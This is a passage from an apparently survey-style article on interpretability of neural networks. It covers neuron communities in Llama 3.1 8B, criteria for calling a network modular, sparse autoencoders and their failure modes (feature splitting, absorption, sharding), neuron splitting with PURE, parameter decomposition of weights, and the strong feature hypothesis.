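The latest work, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), combines a graph with causal tests. For each of ten million prompts, it identified the five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that most affected the predicted word. The graph connects two neurons if they are influential on the same prompts much more often than expected by chance. An algorithm then found thousands of tightly connected groups, or communities, of up to 128 neurons.

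The researchers tested the communities on ten million new prompts. Removing a community had to change the model's predictions substantially, and removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers had to do so too. Keeping the community while removing the other neurons in those layers had to leave the predictions almost unchanged. The researchers always kept a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts.

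After "an", one community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured the change in predictions on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

| Removed from the six layers | Median change |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Everything except four always-influential neurons | 3.15 |
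| Everything except those four and the six | 0.053 |

Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with almost everything else, perhaps because some of the other neurons make different words more likely. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so an experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would have missed the community.

The community also seems fairly specific. Of the 20,339 prompts on which its full version passed all the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". That figure may overstate how specific it is, because prompts that need the community together with other neurons in the same layers fail the test and aren't counted.

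These groups recur more reliably than the task circuits because they do much narrower jobs. Choosing a word after *an* could plausibly have a single mechanism, but answering a science question probably doesn't. The always-influential neurons also support the idea of a shared part like P. Three of the four in the table are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed by hand.

Most of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. On 10.3% of new prompts, some community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. On the other prompts, the computation may be spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed the right group. A search for neurons would also miss modules that exist only as subspaces, like those Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

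### What would justify calling a network modular?

No single measurement is enough, but together the following would make a strong case, whether the modules are sets of neurons, weights or subspaces:

- The same parts matter on new inputs that call for the function, and the function is narrow enough to have one mechanism.
- Removing the parts does more harm than removing a control set of similar size and type, whose removal changes the activity by a similar amount.
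- The function survives when the experimenter keeps these parts and removes the rest of the same layers.
- Removing them spares other functions, including the worst affected one, and removing another module does the reverse.
- Other attribution and ablation methods give similar results, and an untrained network doesn't.

High scores for clusterability or neuron selectivity are not on the list, although they can suggest where to look for modules.

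By this standard, the networks that Ranka and colleagues trained support the weak form of the paradox if "organisation" means concentrated influence, but not yet if it means modularity.

The neuron communities in Llama come closer to meeting the standard. The main missing experiment is to remove each community in turn and measure how much performance drops on prompts that depend on the others.

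## Do learned features or parameter components separate what neurons mix?

A group of neurons can act as a module even if none of them has a single meaning, so researchers have looked for better units than neurons. Sparse autoencoders search for these units in a layer's activations, and parameter decomposition searches for them in the weights. If either method worked perfectly, it would resolve much of the paradox by showing that circuits that look tangled when described in terms of neurons are made of parts with one meaning each. In practice, both methods separate many meanings but leave some mixed.

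### Learning a dictionary of features

Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders after failing to train language models with monosemantic neurons. They had pushed sparsity so far that only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. This happens because the usual training loss for language models can be lower when a neuron mixes features. Suppose a model has a single on-or-off neuron, and each input contains one of four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3=0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is only $\ln 2=0.69$.

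An autoencoder leaves the model alone and rewrites the activations $x$ of one of its layers. It computes an activation $f_i$ for each feature, then adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}\bigl(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\bigr),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i .$$

Training adjusts all of these weights, biases and directions to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

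The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could get around the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

The earlier layer of two neurons shows why the penalty can separate meanings. Signal $a$ lies along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and signal $b$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose each is either absent or has strength 1. When only $a$ is present, both neurons have an activation of 0.71. A dictionary of the two neurons' own directions then has a total activity of 1.41, while a dictionary of the two signals' directions has a total of 1. The totals are the same when only $b$ is present, if signs are ignored. But when both signals are present, the activations are $(1.41, 0)$, and the penalty is lower for the neuron dictionary, which has a total of 1.41 compared with 2 for the signal dictionary.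 If $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally common, the average penalty is lower for the signal dictionary only if each signal is present less than about 59% of the time.

Separation therefore depends on features being rare and on the autoencoder being sparse. The autoencoders that Ranka and colleagues trained on topographic networks were not sparse. The sparsity penalty also makes feature activations too small. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best activation for a feature of strength 1 is 0.9. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders reduce it by discarding activations below a learned threshold.

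In 2023, Bricken and colleagues got encouraging results by training an autoencoder with 4,096 features on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of each unit's activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't think of any explanation. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. One feature responded to Hebrew, which no neuron clearly did. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. It learned many features for single tokens but few others that made sense, so the structure in the original features did not come from the text alone.

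### What a dictionary misses or divides

Those features did not capture everything the layer does, and a circuit drawn with features leaves out whatever they miss. Replacing the neurons' activity with the reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, still lost 5.5%. Newer autoencoders for larger models also miss some of the activity. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* tested the larger of the publicly released Gemma Scope autoencoders on two Gemma models and found that they reproduced 71% to 77% of the variation in activations, though the autoencoders may not have suited the test data.

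Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better partly by *feature splitting*, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 there were many more. One dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Each could be monosemantic, but the number of parts in a circuit then depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. This could help explain why Arora and colleagues found that circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits of neurons.

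*Absorption* leaves a feature silent on some inputs where it should fire. Suppose a dictionary has features for animals and for dogs. Both should fire for a dog, but the autoencoder can activate fewer features by adding the animal direction to the dog feature and leaving the animal feature silent. The animal feature then looks like a detector for animals except dogs. Someone who ablated it, seeing no effect on text about dogs, could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of an animal there.

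*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related failure called *sharding*, in which features fire in different contexts but produce nearly the same output. In an autoencoder for a small Pythia model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their output directions had a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction to prompts where neither feature was active raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). A circuit diagram would show the features as two parts with separate functions, although they affect the model in much the same way.

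### Features that still mix meanings

The same evaluation, from October 2026, covered more than 600 autoencoders and asked whether the features that account for most of the activity are as clean as the rest. For each feature, a language model wrote a description, and a judge used it to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. The researchers sorted features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activation:

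$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j|f_j(x)|}.$$

The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder, Gated and JumpReLU. A lower score could also mean that a feature is harder to describe rather than more mixed. But dominant features were also more likely to fire outside a single concept in autoencoders for synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true concepts and needed no judge.

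So averaging over all features slightly overstates how clean the commonly used ones are. Dominance measures a feature's share of activity, not its effect on the output, so this doesn't show that the features most important to the model are mixed.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, from November 2026, links monosemanticity to how distinguishable a dictionary's features are. If at most $K$ features are active at once, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, then each combination of features produces a unique pattern of activity as long as

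$$\mu<\frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

With ten active features, for example, all overlaps must stay below 0.053. Real dictionaries rarely meet this condition for every pair of features and every input. The paper sets $\mu$ to the overlap that a fraction $q$ of feature pairs stay within, and $K$ to the number of active features that the same fraction of inputs stay within. Its "stability" score is the largest $q$ for which the condition still holds. The name is slightly misleading, because the score doesn't measure whether retraining the autoencoder would produce the same features.

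More stable dictionaries had more monosemantic features, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. The correlation was positive in all eight combinations of dataset and model, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93. Each of the 40 points averages several dictionaries of the same type, trained on different layers or stages of one model. The result therefore doesn't show that the more distinguishable features within a dictionary are more monosemantic. The points also cover only five types of autoencoder, each used in eight settings. Some types keep fewer features active, which makes the stability condition easier to meet and could separately make features more selective.

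The most stable type of autoencoder, BiJumpReLU, reproduced 95% to 97% of the variation in language models' activations, but it may have come close to memorising its training data. Each language-model autoencoder had more than 210,000 features but was trained on only 300,000 activations, about 1.4 per feature. Even the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 60,000 activations per feature. The monosemanticity score is based on up to ten examples that activate a feature and is the largest share of them that fit one concept, so a feature that activates on only one example gets a perfect score.

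### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

A polysemantic neuron can also be divided without learning a new dictionary. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the idea that each meaning reaches the neuron through a different circuit. They worked on the second-to-last layer of ResNet image classifiers. For neuron $k$, they measured how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to its activation:

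$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A$ is a neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2u+3v)$, where $u$ detects part of a lipstick and $v$ part of a boar. A lipstick photograph with $u=1.5$ and $v=0$ gives an activation of 3, and so does a boar photograph with $u=0$ and $v=1$. The activation can't distinguish them, but the contributions can, since they are $(3,0)$ for the lipstick and $(0,3)$ for the boar.

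They calculated these contributions for the 100 images that activated each neuron most and sorted the images into two clusters. The images for one real neuron separated into lipsticks and boars, and those for another into printed letters and orcas. These clusters were more coherent, as measured with the image model CLIP, than clusters based on activations in the neuron's own layer, which also reflect irrelevant parts of the image. When they used CLIP to sort the images, only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons had images that split into much more coherent clusters. This suggests that most neurons were fairly monosemantic on the images that activated them most.

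The method can also show that a neuron that appears to mix meanings has only one. One neuron fires for toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP puts in separate groups. The network seems to process them alike because both contain triangular shapes. Checking whether the same lower-layer neurons drive both responses gives better evidence about the network's own categories than comparing the pictures using another model.

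A mixed neuron can therefore have one meaning within each circuit that feeds it. But the next layer receives the same value, 3, for the lipstick and the boar, so it needs other neurons to tell them apart. Dreyer and colleagues did not test what happens in the layers after the neuron, or whether disabling one of the incoming circuits would remove only one meaning.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms instead of meanings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the motivation: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. In the most developed version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

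$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}.$$

Component $c$ measures how far the input lies along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can handle mechanisms in superposition.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the choice depends on the training objective. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the approach to a chosen subset of a model's data, lists four requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible. The fourth requirement, which is the strictest, is that removing any combination of the unneeded components must leave the output unchanged.

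To enforce this, a second network learns to estimate how much each component matters for each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the component by a value between $g$ and 1, and the output must hardly change. An unneeded component has $g = 0$, so it can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) chose these values at random, while Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the values that change the output most.

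This discourages splitting. If a decomposition contains three copies of one mechanism, each marked as needed in a different context, the output is right when only the relevant copy is on. With all three on, the output is three times too large, and the decomposition fails. In tests on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also tested transcoders, which are relatives of autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of features these used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

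The requirement also resembles half of a double dissociation, since each component has to be removable whenever the input doesn't need it. But a component that nearly every token needs is rarely tested this way. One pair of components, needed on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, makes the model attend to recent words. The pair works across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism.

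### How a princess becomes "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two paths that contribute most to this prediction. In one, components in the first layer turn "princess" into a signal associated with women, and attention in the last layer carries this signal to the word "lost". Removing the final component of that path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts from "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

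They then looked for the smallest set of components that predicts "her", once with the search for damaging combinations and once without.

| Components in the set | Probability of "her" with only these on | With the others set to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six components form a circuit that almost exactly matches the two main paths. They are enough to produce the answer, and with only those six on, the model is more confident than usual. But they don't fully explain how the model does this, because they leave out the components that suppress other predictions. Many published circuits could look small for the same reason, since most researchers don't search for the most damaging combination of the remaining components.

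One of the six appears to be polysemantic. It is active for female names and words about women, but also in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. A decomposition can produce such components because two mechanisms that write in the same direction add up to a single simple part:

$$u\,v_1^{\mathsf T}+u\,v_2^{\mathsf T}=u\,(v_1+v_2)^{\mathsf T}.$$

To discourage merging several computations into one component, Bushnaq and colleagues use a penalty that grows faster than the number of times a component is used. Two components used 100 times each therefore incur a smaller total penalty than one used 200 times. The princess circuit suggests that the penalty only partly works.

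The reconstruction is also imperfect. With only the components marked as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search still finds combinations that ruin the output completely.

A forum post announcing the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found otherwise when they applied it to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B. A judge saw four examples that activate a component and one that doesn't, and picked the odd one out only 20% of the time, no better than guessing. With components from their own method, the judge succeeded 62% of the time. This method uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to switch components on and off, and it learns from the matrix's output instead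 of the model's final output. They also applied it to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. However, they dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, so their components may split the way autoencoder features do.

### Would a complete list of features describe the computation?

According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, a network's computation consists entirely of features with single, understandable meanings, each with its own direction. A long enough list of features would then describe the network completely, and one could check the network's safety by going through the list.

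Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features, but some of their results favour the idea that they are. The Hebrew feature reappeared in a second copy of the model, with a correlation of 0.92. Artificially activating a feature made the model write matching text. They also conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features", which small dictionaries summarise and larger ones show in more detail. If so, feature splitting reflects this added detail and is not a flaw.

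But a larger dictionary can hide the network's structure. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A large enough dictionary could instead learn one entry for each of the nine colour-shape combinations. Each entry would have a clear meaning, but the dictionary wouldn't show that the network represents colour and shape independently.

Some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output and makes sense only to someone who understands the loop. Other knowledge may not be represented by a direction. A chess program can prefer one move because it searched thousands of continuations, without representing the reason anywhere. A language model might similarly follow a rule through many small heuristics, without representing the rule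 itself. Even where a feature exists, naming it may explain little. A feature for Arabic could depend on the alphabet alone or also on grammar, and these would involve very different computations.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* compares autoencoder features with about 2,100 concepts from HowNet, a hand-made database of word meanings. Only about 1% of the concepts matched a single feature almost perfectly, and most needed more than six. This seems to be evidence against one feature per concept, but it could be a result of the autoencoders' size, at least for the smallest model. Each of that model's autoencoders had 147,000 features and only 123,000 words to learn from, so it had room to give every word its own feature. Any concept that covers many words would then need many features, however the network represents it.

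These objections still allow the weaker claim that networks represent many meaningful things as directions. That is enough for finding a particular dangerous feature, but not for ruling out all of them. It is also enough to explain the paradox. Saha and colleagues separated computations in recurrent networks by removing subspaces, without first listing the features inside them.

The strong hypothesis is testable in principle. Bricken and colleagues suggest replacing each feature's activation with the value a language model predicts from the feature's description, then checking how well the network still works. In 2023 they estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000. If the network still worked well, that would show that the descriptions capture what its features represent. Researchers would still need to examine the weights to learn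 how each feature is computed from earlier ones.
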